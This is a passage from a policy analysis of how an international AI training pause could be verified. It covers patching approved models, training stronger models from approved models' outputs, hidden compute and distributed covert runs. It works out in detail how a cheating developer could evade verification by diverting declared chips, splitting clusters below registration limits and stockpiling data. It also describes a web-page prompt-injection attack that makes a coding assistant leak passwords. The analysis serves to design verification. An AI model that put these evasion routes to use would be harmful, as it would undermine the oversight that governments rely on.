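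It may be best for a pause to first allow all models that existed by a set date, then remove those that fail specific tests, starting with the most capable. Requiring every model to pass before anyone could run it would in effect shut them all down, possibly for a long time, since there were already 50 to 100 large models in mid-2025. A model recently involved in a serious attack could be an exception and stay off until its developer showed that the problem was fixed.

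### Finished models that nobody has released

A date rule also has to define what counts as an existing model. MIRI's draft refers to any AI "created before this Agreement entered into force", released or not. A company could therefore finish a model in secret the day before the agreement took effect and start selling it afterwards.

In September, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it considered too risky. Under MIRI's wording, the treaty would let OpenAI run that model. The AI Futures Project's 100% rule would stop OpenAI from improving its unreleased models, but the proposal does not settle whether OpenAI could begin selling one of them.

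Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training, so a company halfway through a run could argue that its latest copy already counted as a model. MIRI's draft would probably then treat the rest of the run as further training, which it limits to 10²³ FLOP. That is less than 2% of a run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the company could not finish such a run. It could still use the half-trained model, which might be more capable than anything on sale.

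If negotiations took months, every developer would have a reason to finish as much training as possible before the deadline. Governments could reduce this incentive by backdating the rule, so that it automatically approved only models on public sale when negotiations began. Other finished models would need a review first. Companies would lose some of the value of models they had already paid to train, but customers would keep access to the models they already had.

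### Changes to an approved model

Suppose a security researcher discovers that certain web pages can trick an approved coding assistant into revealing its users' passwords. The developer can block such pages the same day with a filter outside the model, but attackers will probably find pages that the filter misses. A more thorough fix is to fine-tune the model on examples of the attack until they no longer work.

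If the model has 100 billion weights and the examples contain 100 million tokens, the repair takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into the original model. But the repair changes the weights, perhaps all of them very slightly. A strict list would identify each approved model by a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its weights that changes if any weight does. The repaired assistant would have a different fingerprint, so it would no longer be on the list, even if it behaved almost exactly as before.

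The developer would then have to leave the faulty version running or withdraw it until the regulator approved the new one. Taking all its models offline for two weeks would cost Anthropic up to $2.6 billion, based on its revenue of about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. Most developers would probably keep the faulty version running, leaving customers exposed to a flaw that the developer already knew how to fix.

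The proposals would treat this repair very differently:

| Rule | Could the developer fine-tune the model to fix the flaw? |
|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Yes, without asking, since the run is far below 10²² FLOP |
| 100% minimum of the AI Futures Project | No, because all computing must serve customers or stay idle |
| 70% and 25% minimums of the same project | Yes, as safety research or from the remaining 5% |
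| Plan A's converted data centres | Not on the converted chips |
| Model locking, as Al Ramiah and colleagues describe it | Yes, but the new weights need a key before release |

The 100% minimum is the least practical here. The AI Futures Project would like a pause to leave room for safety research, but expects that to be complicated. Under the 70% rule, a developer that counted the repair as safety research would normally have to publish its code and results, which could help attackers target anyone who had not yet installed the fix. The developer could ask the auditors for permission to withhold the details, or draw on the 5% that it may use as it likes.

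MIRI's draft would easily permit the repair, but it would also permit much more. Training runs can go unreported up to a limit of 10²² FLOP, about 170 times what the repair needs. The limit applies to each run separately, and the definitions do not specify when several small runs on the same model count as one large one. Even a small run can matter, because the fine-tuning that exposes a hidden ability during a test could also make that ability available to the developer, who could describe the fine-tuning as a security patch.

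Limiting each model's yearly total would close part of this gap. Weekly repairs of 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP would add up to about 3 × 10²¹ in a year, less than a third of 10²², so a regulator could apply the 10²² limit to a year's changes instead of a single run and still leave plenty of room for security work. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that could keep such a total automatically by passing along a record of all the computing that went into a set of weights. However, their total counts from the start of training, so a model that had already reached the limit could never be repaired unless the regulator kept a separate allowance for patches.

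Urgent repairs would also need provisional approval. The developer could install the patch at once and give both versions to the regulator, which would run the same tests on each. If the new version was better at dangerous tasks or at AI research, the developer would have to go back to the old one and rely on filters. MIRI's draft has a similar arrangement for new training runs, in which officials approve a set of small changes in advance and the developer reports any it makes. The draft does not extend this to models already in service, though the technical body could probably do so through its power to make exceptions.

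A developer can also make a model more capable without changing its weights, by giving it better instructions, letting it run programs, connecting it to a company's internal systems or having many copies work together. None of this changes the model's fingerprint. MIRI's draft leaves prompting out of its definition of the methods used to create frontier models, although the team recognises that a new way of prompting could make an old model much better at an important task. Its commentary also suggests restricting research on better methods of inference. A company might therefore be allowed to use a new technique even though its researchers were not allowed to look for it.

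Developers change their products constantly, so reviewing every software update would make an ordinary service impossible to run. It would be more practical to require approval only for changes that let the model do something new and potentially dangerous, such as operate other companies' computers or direct large numbers of copies of itself. Faster inference software would not need approval under this rule, but it would let the same chips run more copies of an approved model, so a regulator worried about the total amount of AI work would have to limit that work separately.

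## How can running an approved model help to train a stronger one?

A developer can save an approved model's answers and train another model on them, even though answering questions doesn't change the approved model. Several published training methods use inference to produce data. All of them still require the developer to update some weights, either on hidden chips during the pause or openly after it ends.

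If the model in training has to generate its own data, the developer must load an unapproved model onto its chips, which inspectors might detect. Otherwise, the developer can get the data it needs by running only approved models. The evidence suggests that an approved model is enough for the early part of training, but that further progress depends increasingly on outputs from the improved model. Most of this evidence comes from small models and from maths problems, whose answers a program can check.

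### Distillation

In distillation, one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). The developer sends the teacher many questions and saves the answers. The student trains on these answers as it would on any other text, and each update makes it more likely to produce the next token that the teacher chose. The teacher's weights never change, and the student can have a different size and design.

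Training a model on a stronger model's outputs can improve it considerably. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) applied reinforcement learning to two versions of the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One version had already learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. After standard reinforcement learning, that version averaged 66.1% on five maths tests, while the other averaged 47.3%. Part of the gap may come from the length of text each could handle, which was 8,000 tokens for the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and 4,000 for the other.

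A student model that copied its teacher perfectly would be no better than the teacher, so distillation mainly helps developers whose own models are behind. According to the AI Futures Project, this is one reason a US slowdown would hold back Chinese companies too.

A student trained on the outputs of several teachers, though, can end up with a wider range of skills than any one of them. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small model on maths and another on logic puzzles. They then trained a fresh copy on the saved outputs of both, and it closely matched the first at maths and the second at logic puzzles. A developer might combine approved models with different strengths in the same way. However, both teachers came from the same original model, which may have made their skills easier to combine.

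Distillation can also work with little data. In their main experiment, Sheng and colleagues put Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights, through 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning and saved the 4,096 attempts from each step. They then trained the original model repeatedly on the last batch alone, which was 0.1% of all the attempts, without marking which attempts were correct. This narrowed its gap to the fully trained model on a set of logic puzzles from 71.9 percentage points to 0.9. Another small model, SmolLM2, needed the last 50 batches to get equally close on a school maths test.

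The last batch was so useful because it came from a model that had already been through 999 updates. The hard part was finding better answers, which the model had done through reinforcement learning, and the saved text passed the results on. Many approved models have been through similar training, so their outputs could probably pass on their skills with little compute too. To produce a model with new skills, the developer needs more than imitation.

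### Keeping only the correct answers

A model learns nothing, on average, from training on its own outputs, because it already gives each output the probability with which it appears in the data. It can learn from them if the developer keeps only the correct outputs.

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p*. Each correct answer is 1/*p* times as common among the attempts that pass the check as it is in the model's ordinary output, or about 3.2 times as common if *p* is 0.31. Training on the selected attempts therefore pushes the model towards solving the problem every time, and some of the improvement usually carries over to similar problems. Researchers have used this method since at least 2022, when a version called STaR appeared.

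An approved model can generate all the attempts, and a program or another approved model can check them. The training that follows is the same as for distillation. The developer could train a copy of the approved model or a different one.

The method works best on problems that the model solves sometimes, because the filter changes nothing if every attempt succeeds and has nothing to keep if every attempt fails. Extra inference can extend the method to problems that the model rarely solves. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. The developer can collect these rare successes and use them to train a model to solve such problems routinely. This is probably the most important way in which running an approved model can help to create a better one.

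More attempts will not help much if each has a one-in-a-million chance of success, because 300 attempts would then produce a success only 0.03% of the time. The check can also fail, since a program that confirms the final number in a maths problem may accept a solution that reached it by bad reasoning. No such program exists for an essay or a business plan, so the developer has to rely on people or another model to judge it.

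### What a dataset would cost

A developer might have ten million problems whose answers a program can check. If an approved model makes 16 attempts at each, averaging 5,000 tokens per attempt, it generates 800 billion tokens.

If the model has 100 billion weights, each token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. An H100 can perform at most roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If it runs at a tenth of that rate while generating text, it produces 500 tokens per second, or 1.8 million an hour. At an assumed cost of $1.80 per chip-hour, a million tokens cost $1, and the whole job of 800 billion tokens costs $800,000.

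The size of the dataset is the number of tokens generated multiplied by the share kept. The cost of each kept token is the cost of generating one divided by that share:

| Share of attempts kept | Tokens in the dataset | Cost per million tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| 31% (5 in 16) | 250 billion | $3.20 |
| 5% | 40 billion | $20 |
| 1% | 8 billion | $100 |

The total cost is $800,000 in every case, about four minutes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue. With 10,000 H100s, the job would take less than two days.

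Finding enough problems would be harder than paying for the answers. The maths collection that Sheng and colleagues used has only about 53,000. The share of answers kept can also be a misleading measure of quality. A 31% success rate might mean that the model always solves 31% of the problems and never the rest, in which case the 250 billion tokens would contain only solutions to problems it could already solve.

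Training the same model once on those 250 billion tokens would take about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than generating the attempts. MIRI's draft treaty would ban that training for an existing model but would not limit the inference that produced the data.

### Repeated rounds

A developer can repeat the process. The model generates attempts, the developer selects or scores them, and training produces a better model that generates the next set. The new model can solve problems that the old one could not, so it supplies new useful examples. From the second round on, however, the model generating the attempts is no longer the approved one.

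Tian and colleagues tested how much this matters. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a total of 4,096 updates and varied how often they replaced the model that generated the attempts:

| Rounds of generation | Updates per round | Average score on five maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 45.7% |
| 2 | 2,048 | 46.1% |
| 4 | 1,024 | 48.0% |
| 8 | 512 | 47.3% |
| 1,024 (standard method) | 4 | 47.3% |

The single-round result is the most relevant to a pause because the original model generated all the attempts, which an approved model could have done lawfully. The model trained on them still finished only 1.6 points behind the one trained by the standard method, which replaced the generator 1,024 times.

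This depended on changes to the training method. Reinforcement learning makes failed attempts less likely, but the model can break down if this goes on for too long. The modified method ignores a failed attempt once the model has become very unlikely to produce part of it. Without the changes, the average score with four rounds was only 41.8%.

For each run, Tian and colleagues reported the version of the model that did best on the tests, which makes the scores look somewhat better than they should. Qwen3-8B, the largest of their five models, scored 48.2% with four rounds and 50.3% with the standard method. That is too little evidence to show that larger models need fresher data, but it makes it risky to assume that the single-round result would hold for frontier models.

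Models can improve a lot by training on their own scored attempts, at least in narrow subjects. Tian and colleagues raised a coding model's score on a programming test from 8.2% to 38.6% in four rounds of such training. Sheng and colleagues raised their model's score on a standard maths test from about 57% to 70% in 1,000 training steps. Neither result shows that a model could keep improving this way indefinitely, or that gains in maths and code would make it better at everything else.

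Old outputs can even make a model worse. Sheng and colleagues also trained the original model on the saved batches in reverse order, starting with the latest. Its maths score rose to about 70% in the first 100 updates, then fell back to about 57% as training moved on to the outputs of earlier, weaker versions. A student trained on the same data in the normal order finished close to the fully trained model.

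Once a new model has overtaken the approved one, training it to copy the approved model's unfiltered answers would probably make it worse. The approved model's correct solutions to problems that the new model still fails could continue to help, but there would be fewer of them as the new model improved.

### Rollouts for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses a model's failed attempts as well as its successful ones. Developers normally load the updated weights into the inference system before generating the next batch of attempts.

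Generating the rollouts often takes most of the time in a reinforcement learning step. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, found that it took 49% of the time per step for fairly short answers and 58% for longer reasoning. They cite other measurements of about 70%, 85% and more than 90%. The share rises with the length of the answers. *SortedRL* (2026) reports 70% when answers can run to 16,000 tokens, and *History Rhymes* (2025) reports more than 95% when they can run to 32,000 or more.

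Generation can account for a much smaller share of the arithmetic than of the time, because it also spends time fetching weights from memory. Training on a token takes about three times as many FLOP as generating it, so if the developer trains once on every token, generation accounts for only a quarter of the arithmetic. If the developer trains on only one attempt in 16, that share rises to 84%. Scoring the attempts can add more inference, and *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts the computation of any model that judges the answers. A judge as large as the model in training would roughly double the inference.

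If the approved model could supply all the rollouts, most of the chip time in a reinforcement learning run could pass as permitted inference. But rollouts become stale as training changes the model. An update makes the model more or less likely to repeat a particular attempt. If an older version made that attempt, the current model might hardly ever make it, and the update may be useless or harmful.

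With ordinary methods, even a short delay can ruin the training. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, trained a small model on rollouts from earlier versions of itself. Training collapsed after about 220 updates when the rollouts were 8 updates old, after about 150 when they were 16 updates old, and after about 130 when they were 32 updates old. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports a milder effect. Raising the number of updates per batch of rollouts from 4 to 16 lowered average accuracy for every algorithm tested, but training continued.

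Better methods tolerate much older rollouts. In *Prosperity Before Collapse*, Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) trained models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights on rollouts at least 256 updates old and matched the results of fresh ones. They found that the usual safeguard against instability also discards many of the most informative tokens. Their method discards only the tokens whose probabilities have changed most, which reduced the share of tokens discarded from 1.22% to 0.06%. Xu and colleagues also restored nearly normal performance by limiting updates that kept pushing the weights in the same direction.

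Smaller updates help too. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the largest stable learning rate, which controls the size of each update, is roughly inversely proportional to the time between refreshes of the generating model, so if the developer refreshes it half as often, each update has to be about half as large. However, smaller updates sometimes only postponed the collapse. Even when training is stable, it can be slower. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that allowing older rollouts slowed early learning.

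There is therefore no fixed age at which rollouts become useless. A pause agreement that relied on staleness to prevent covert reinforcement learning would depend on the weaknesses of current algorithms, and people could probably keep improving the algorithms during the pause.

Even the 256-update result does not show that a fixed approved model is enough, because the generating model in that experiment kept improving, although it was always behind the model being trained. After 2,000 updates, the rollouts came from a version that had been through more than 1,700. Tian and colleagues' single-round experiment is a much closer test, and it suggests that a fixed generator can support thousands of updates to a small maths model. But for a long run on harder tasks, the developer would probably have to generate rollouts with the unapproved model.

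### Stockpiling data for after the pause

A developer could benefit from permitted inference without training in secret. It could run only approved models, save the outputs and have a large dataset ready for its next model when the pause ends. The AI Futures Project warns about this kind of stockpiling.

The stockpile could be very large. At the rate in the example above, the equivalent of about 61,000 H100s, or 1% of the chips that the five leading American developers had at the end of 2025, would generate about 960 trillion tokens in a year at a cost of nearly $1 billion. If filtering removed 99% of them, the remaining 9.6 trillion would be about as many as it takes to pretrain a large model. They would be far less varied than ordinary training text unless the developer had a huge supply of different problems.

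In reinforcement learning, generating rollouts in advance would mostly give a developer a faster start. If generation takes 49% to 85% of training time, a developer that already had its first set of rollouts could finish the first round about two to seven times as fast. Later rounds would need new rollouts from the improved model, so the developer could not generate data for the whole run in advance.

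Correct proofs and working programs would keep their value as training data better than ordinary answers from an approved model. They are still correct after ten years, and finding one may have taken thousands of attempts. The developer could generate more ordinary answers at any time, and a better model might learn nothing from them.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that a durable halt has to cover data as well as computing power and algorithms, since progress in one can make up for limits on another. For example, stockpiling data during a pause would add to the overhang even if nobody made new chips, and a longer pause would give developers more time to do it.

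### Why measuring computation does not reveal the purpose

When a customer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug, the assistant might write a change, run the tests and report that they pass. The saved record then contains a problem, an attempt and a score, so it could serve as a rollout even though the customer only wanted working software.

Generating 1,000 tokens takes the same amount of computation whether they go to a customer or into a training set. Gholipour and colleagues note that developers generate rollouts with the same inference software they use to serve the public. A meter that counts only operations would record the same total for the 800 billion tokens in the example as for 800 million ordinary 1,000-token answers, which is less than one answer for each of ChatGPT's weekly users.

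Deliberately generating training data has some recognisable features. It often involves many attempts at the same problem, with nobody waiting for each reply. Gholipour and colleagues add that reinforcement learning needs a record of the probability the model gave to each token, which chatbot users rarely want. But a count of operations doesn't show any of these features, and all of them can have innocent explanations. A company might run a model 16 times on a difficult problem and use the best answer, or process millions of documents overnight.

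Even knowing who the customer is may not be enough to detect covert training. The AI Futures Project points out that an AI developer could have an outside company generate synthetic data or rollouts, filter them and send them back. The developer would be making a genuine sale of inference to an external customer, so it would count towards any minimum share of computing that the developer had to sell.

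## How much hidden compute would a covert training run need?

A developer can lawfully collect training data from an approved model, but it still needs chips to update a model's weights. It could secretly use some of its declared compute (chips that are registered and open to verification) or use undeclared compute (chips the verifier doesn't know about). The more undeclared chips it has, the less training it has to risk running on declared ones.

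### The size of a frontier run

William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician and co-author of the proposal for a decade-long pause using inference-only chips, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. This estimate comes from the proposal team, not OpenAI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, and notes that a few chips are enough to run it afterwards.

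If the run took 100,000 chips for five months, it used 500,000 chip-months. The world has chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. A cheat with a small fraction of these could repeat the run, given enough time:

| Hidden share of the world's compute | H100 equivalents | Time to repeat the run if Astra's chips were H100s | Time if they were GB200s |
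|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000,000 | About two weeks | About five weeks |
| 1% | 200,000 | 2.5 months | 5.7 months |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 25 months | 57 months |

The last column is probably closer to the truth, because OpenAI likely used newer chips than the H100. A GB200, for example, does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. Both columns assume that the cheat's chips work as efficiently as OpenAI's.

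Developers normally avoid runs as long as 25 months, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods can finish first. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates the longest run worth attempting as

*T* = 1 / (*g*<sub>hardware</sub> + *g*<sub>software</sub> + *g*<sub>spending</sub>),

where each *g* is a continuous yearly growth rate. At recent rates, *T* is about four and a half months. Rahman then supposes that a treaty slows improvement to 6% a year for hardware and 50% for software, with spending growing by 3%. The three rates add up to about 0.49, so *T* rises to about two years. A pause therefore makes slow covert runs more worthwhile, because the frontier is no longer moving away.

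Better algorithms would also shorten the run. If algorithms improved at the reduced rate of 50% a year, a run started a year later would take about 17 months instead of 25. The cheat could develop them on the hidden chips, and Scher points out that checks on monitored chips cannot prevent this.

### How many chips could stay hidden?

The AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation (80% confidence interval, quoted by a commenter under *Additional research for Plan A*). Even the 0.1% figure, the optimistic end of the range for a verifier, assumes that the United States carries out Plan A competently.

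Even a small share can be a lot of chips. The same discussion gives a median of 1.5 million H100 equivalents for the secret project, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers it. That is 7.5% of today's total. It would be at most 1.4% only if the world had at least 107 million H100 equivalents, so the estimate must refer to a future with many more chips. With 1.5 million, the project could repeat Astra's training in ten days to three and a half weeks without using any declared chips.

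A pause agreed today might start with a larger hidden share. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China, which left 3.36 million with smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

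A million chips is about 5% of the total, so 5% is a reasonable working assumption for a pause agreed with little preparation. It is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because many of the missing chips probably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has looked into, and one party is unlikely to control them all.

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can escape existing controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of today's world total (range 1.5% to 8%). Indictments and investigative reporting had provided evidence of nearly 300,000.

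China could declare smuggled chips under a treaty, but these chips lack the sales records that inspectors would use to check whether the declaration was complete. Barnett adds that governments expecting a pause might stockpile chips beforehand and might refuse to let inspectors count the chips in sensitive military data centres. Even an honest government would then find it hard to prove that it had declared everything.

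### Tracking chips and finding hidden sites

Tracking chips is probably easier than searching for secret data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend it in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, partly because a few companies control the supply chain and partly because many small data centres may be able to train a model together.

New chips are easier to track than existing ones. TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. One of these machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and shipping to a monitored site. If this tracking failed, governments could halt production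 at the few factories involved.

For existing chips, inspectors would compare the owners' declarations with sales records, company accounts and tax returns. Fithian thinks these records would reveal most of the chips, because an American business that buys $10 million of computers will normally report the purchase to claim the tax deduction. This is a good argument about companies, but a government that wanted to hide chips could falsify the records.

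Inspectors could then visit each site, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. They could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal from a server at a known place. Because no reply can travel faster than light, a quick one shows that the chip is nearby. The method depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could have a different device answer instead. Rahman notes that many existing chips lack the firmware for such checks and cannot be upgraded.

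Ordinary computers could probably stay outside the system. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that an H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper phone or laptop cannot contain one, and that delays and memory limits make hundreds of small chips a poor substitute. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that progress in low-bandwidth training could eventually make consumer chips useful.

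Satellites and electricity records could help find undeclared sites, but mostly large ones. A site with 10,000 H100 equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. It could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but would need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building that small. A site with 1,000 H100 equivalents could use the kind of air-cooled chillers found on hospitals and hotels. A site with 100 would fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

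Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searched satellite images for data centres. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts but none of the smaller ones. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Concealment would make sites harder to find, and they cannot rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100 equivalents, though they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

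Electricity use is also a weak sign of covert training. A power company can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but that load could come from a cryptocurrency mine, a factory or a large hospital. A site drawing 100 kilowatts would look like any of millions of ordinary commercial customers.

Human sources could reveal sites that look ordinary from outside. Rahman suggests adapting the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays people 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. Rahman expects this to work well against companies but poorly against states, because one country's programme cannot easily reach people inside another government's secret project. Inspectors could follow up tips at short notice. Under their last nuclear arms treaty, the United States and Russia allowed each other up to 18 inspections a year.

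These methods work better if governments start before the pause, because a cheat with a year's warning can hide chips. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States begin preparing verification measures through its existing AI dialogue with China.

If inspectors tracked every new chip, the hidden share of compute would fall even if they found no hidden chips. With total compute growing 2.6-fold a year, a fixed stock that began at 5% would be 1.9% after one year and 0.7% after two. But the million hidden chips could still train as much as before, and if the cheater could keep diverting new chips, the danger would grow. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) notes that when compute keeps growing during a pause, a secret project catches up with the frozen frontier sooner, even if the initial capability gap is the same.

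### Training on many small sites

A covert training run on 20,000 H100 equivalents in one building would need about 20 megawatts, enough that satellites could probably detect the site. Splitting the chips among 20 buildings would make each one look much more ordinary. Until recently, splitting them up would have made training impractical, because the chips had to exchange weight changes constantly. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while and then send only a compressed summary of what changed.

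Rahman built a simulator to see whether such methods could get around MIRI's draft treaty, which leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 equivalents unregistered. The simulator suggests that a developer using only unregistered clusters could reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP with about $1.6 million of hardware. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would take $31 million of hardware, and 10²⁶ about $3.8 billion.

The result is a serious problem for MIRI's limit, but less serious for a pause that only aims to stop models better than Astra. At 40% of an H100's maximum speed, 500,000 chip-months is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than twice that on GB200s. Training also becomes less efficient as the developer adds sites, because each site has too little memory for a large model and the developer instead trains a small one for much longer than is optimal. Rahman estimates that the 10²⁶ FLOP run would produce a model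 no better than one from a well-designed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP run in one data centre.

These numbers depend on extrapolation. The largest published run using this family of methods trained a model with 72 billion weights and took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and most of the experiments behind the simulator used no more than 16 copies of a much smaller model. Rahman considers it a robust finding that developers could exceed the legal limits, but considers the exact figures above 10²⁶ FLOP very uncertain. The methods may also improve.

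Rahman proposes registering clusters by memory as well as speed. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster of them can hold a much larger model than 16 H100s while staying below the treaty's speed limit. The proposal would require registration for any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A later passage gives the threshold as 4,000 gigabytes, but this seems to be a mistake, since Rahman uses a 4,000-gigabyte cluster as an example of what the new rule should catch.

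The memory limit would reduce the largest model that fits in one unregistered cluster from about 240 billion weights to 91 billion. The developer could still spread a larger model over several sites, but would lose more efficiency. Rahman expects the limit to require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and to raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by about 50%.

A 50% increase in cost would not deter a government, but the additional sites might expose it. Hiding 20,000 H100 equivalents in clusters of 16 would already take 1,250 sites, each needing power, repairs and people who know something about it. An inspector who found one site could look for evidence of the others. Capping or monitoring internet traffic seems less promising, since Rahman thinks a determined developer could easily disguise its traffic. Governments could also lower the 16-chip limit, but they would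 then have to monitor many more businesses and universities.

### Sending part of the work to declared chips

So far we have assumed that the hidden chips do all the computation. In reinforcement learning, generating rollouts can take most of the compute. If the cheater could generate them on declared chips that were supposed to be serving customers, the hidden chips would only have to update the weights.

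Let *u* be the undeclared share of all compute, and *s* the share of the run's work that consists of weight updates. On the hidden chips alone, the run takes a time proportional to 1/*u*. If they do only the updates, it takes *s*/*u*, so the run goes up to 1/*s* times faster. For every unit of updating, the declared chips have to do (1 − *s*)/*s* units of generation in the same time. The share of all compute that the cheat has to divert is therefore

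*d* = *u*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

Suppose weight updates are 5% of the work, about what the most extreme measurements for very long answers suggest. The run could then go 20 times faster than on the hidden chips alone, but the cheat would have to divert 19 times as much compute as it had hidden. A cheat that had hidden 5% of the world's chips would need the other 95%, leaving nothing for customers, while one that had hidden 0.1% would need only another 1.9%.

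The result depends heavily on *s*:

| Weight updates as a share of the work (*s*) | Maximum speed-up | Diverted share if *u* = 5% | If *u* = 1% | If *u* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 times | 95% | 19% | 1.9% |
| 16% | 6 times | 26% | 5.3% | 0.53% |
| 50% | 2 times | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |

This is simple arithmetic, not a forecast. It probably overstates what a cheat could achieve, because it assumes that data and models can move freely between hidden and declared chips. The cheat would have to keep loading its new, unapproved model onto the declared chips and sending the rollouts back to the hidden ones, and verification is meant to prevent both. If the declared chips could run only approved models, the data they supplied would become less useful as the hidden model improved.

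The formula is also of little use for pretraining, in which nearly all the work is updating weights. If half of a run's work were pretraining and the other half were reinforcement learning with *s* at 5%, updates would make up 52.5% of the work, so diverting inference would make the run less than twice as fast. Every leading developer would already have a frontier model on the first day of a pause. Secretly continuing that model's reinforcement learning is the more dangerous case, because the developer can skip pretraining.

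A country's own chip supply also limits how much it can divert. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, or 14% of the world's total. If China had hidden 20,000 of them, the full 20-fold speed-up would take 380,000 more, nearly 14% of its supply. If it had hidden 200,000, the same speed-up would take another 3.8 million, more than it has. Diverting every declared chip in the country would in that case make the run about 14 times as fast, but inspectors would certainly notice.

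### How accurate the accounting has to be

A verifier will never know what every chip did in every second, because some chips will be idle or broken and some records will be wrong. Suppose the verifier can guarantee only that unexplained work on declared chips is no more than a share *d* of all compute. Diverting that share to a covert run can raise the cheat's useful compute from *u* to *u* + *d*, which makes the run 1 + *d*/*u* times as fast, until it reaches its maximum speed-up. The verifier therefore has to keep *d* below *u* to prevent diverted inference from doubling the run's speed.

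A smaller hidden share thus requires more accurate accounting. If 5% of the world's compute is hidden, using another 2% whose work auditors can't explain makes the covert run 1.4 times as fast. If only 0.1% is hidden, the same 2% is enough for the full 20-fold speed-up, so an audit that explained 98% of the world's computing might still miss nearly all the compute the covert run needed.

But keeping the speed-up small is not enough if the hidden chips could already train a model quickly on their own. *AI breakout time* suggests a better goal, based on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which was designed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. For AI, breakout time could mean the time a cheat would need to finish a forbidden model. To get at least a year's warning of another Astra-sized run, governments would have to keep the hidden and diverted chips together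 to about 42,000 H100 equivalents if Astra's chips were H100s, or 95,000 if they were GB200s. That is between 0.2% and 0.5% of today's total.

| Undeclared share (*u*) | Unexplained work that could double the speed of a covert run | Unexplained work allowed with a one-year breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | None, since the hidden chips alone need about two to five weeks |
| 1% | 1% | None, since the hidden chips alone need about three to six months |
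| 0.1% | 0.1% | About 0.1% to 0.4% |

If 5% or 1% of compute is hidden, even perfect records of the declared chips would not give governments a year's warning. Governments would have to find more of the hidden chips before allowing inference to resume at full scale, or accept a shorter warning. If 0.1% is hidden, a one-year breakout time is possible, but the verifier has to account for all but 0.1% to 0.4% of the world's compute. This would be very hard with usage logs alone, because ordinary faults and idle time could easily exceed that margin.

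The margin would also shrink as a share of total compute as the number of permitted chips grew. Diverting 380,000 H100 equivalents would take 1.9% of today's compute, but less than 0.3% after two more years of growth at the recent rate. A verifier could tolerate larger gaps in the accounts if the diverted chips couldn't practically receive the new model or send rollouts back.

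## Can limits on data links and memory allow inference but block training?

Declared chips are useful for covert training only if they can exchange enough data. Racks that train a model together have to share their weight changes, and racks that generate rollouts for a hidden site need each new version of the model. Customers of an approved model mostly send and receive text, which is much smaller. Governments could therefore make the links between racks too slow for weights but fast enough for text, and regularly erase what the racks have stored. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that five include limits on the speed or delay of links.

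### Why training moves so much more data

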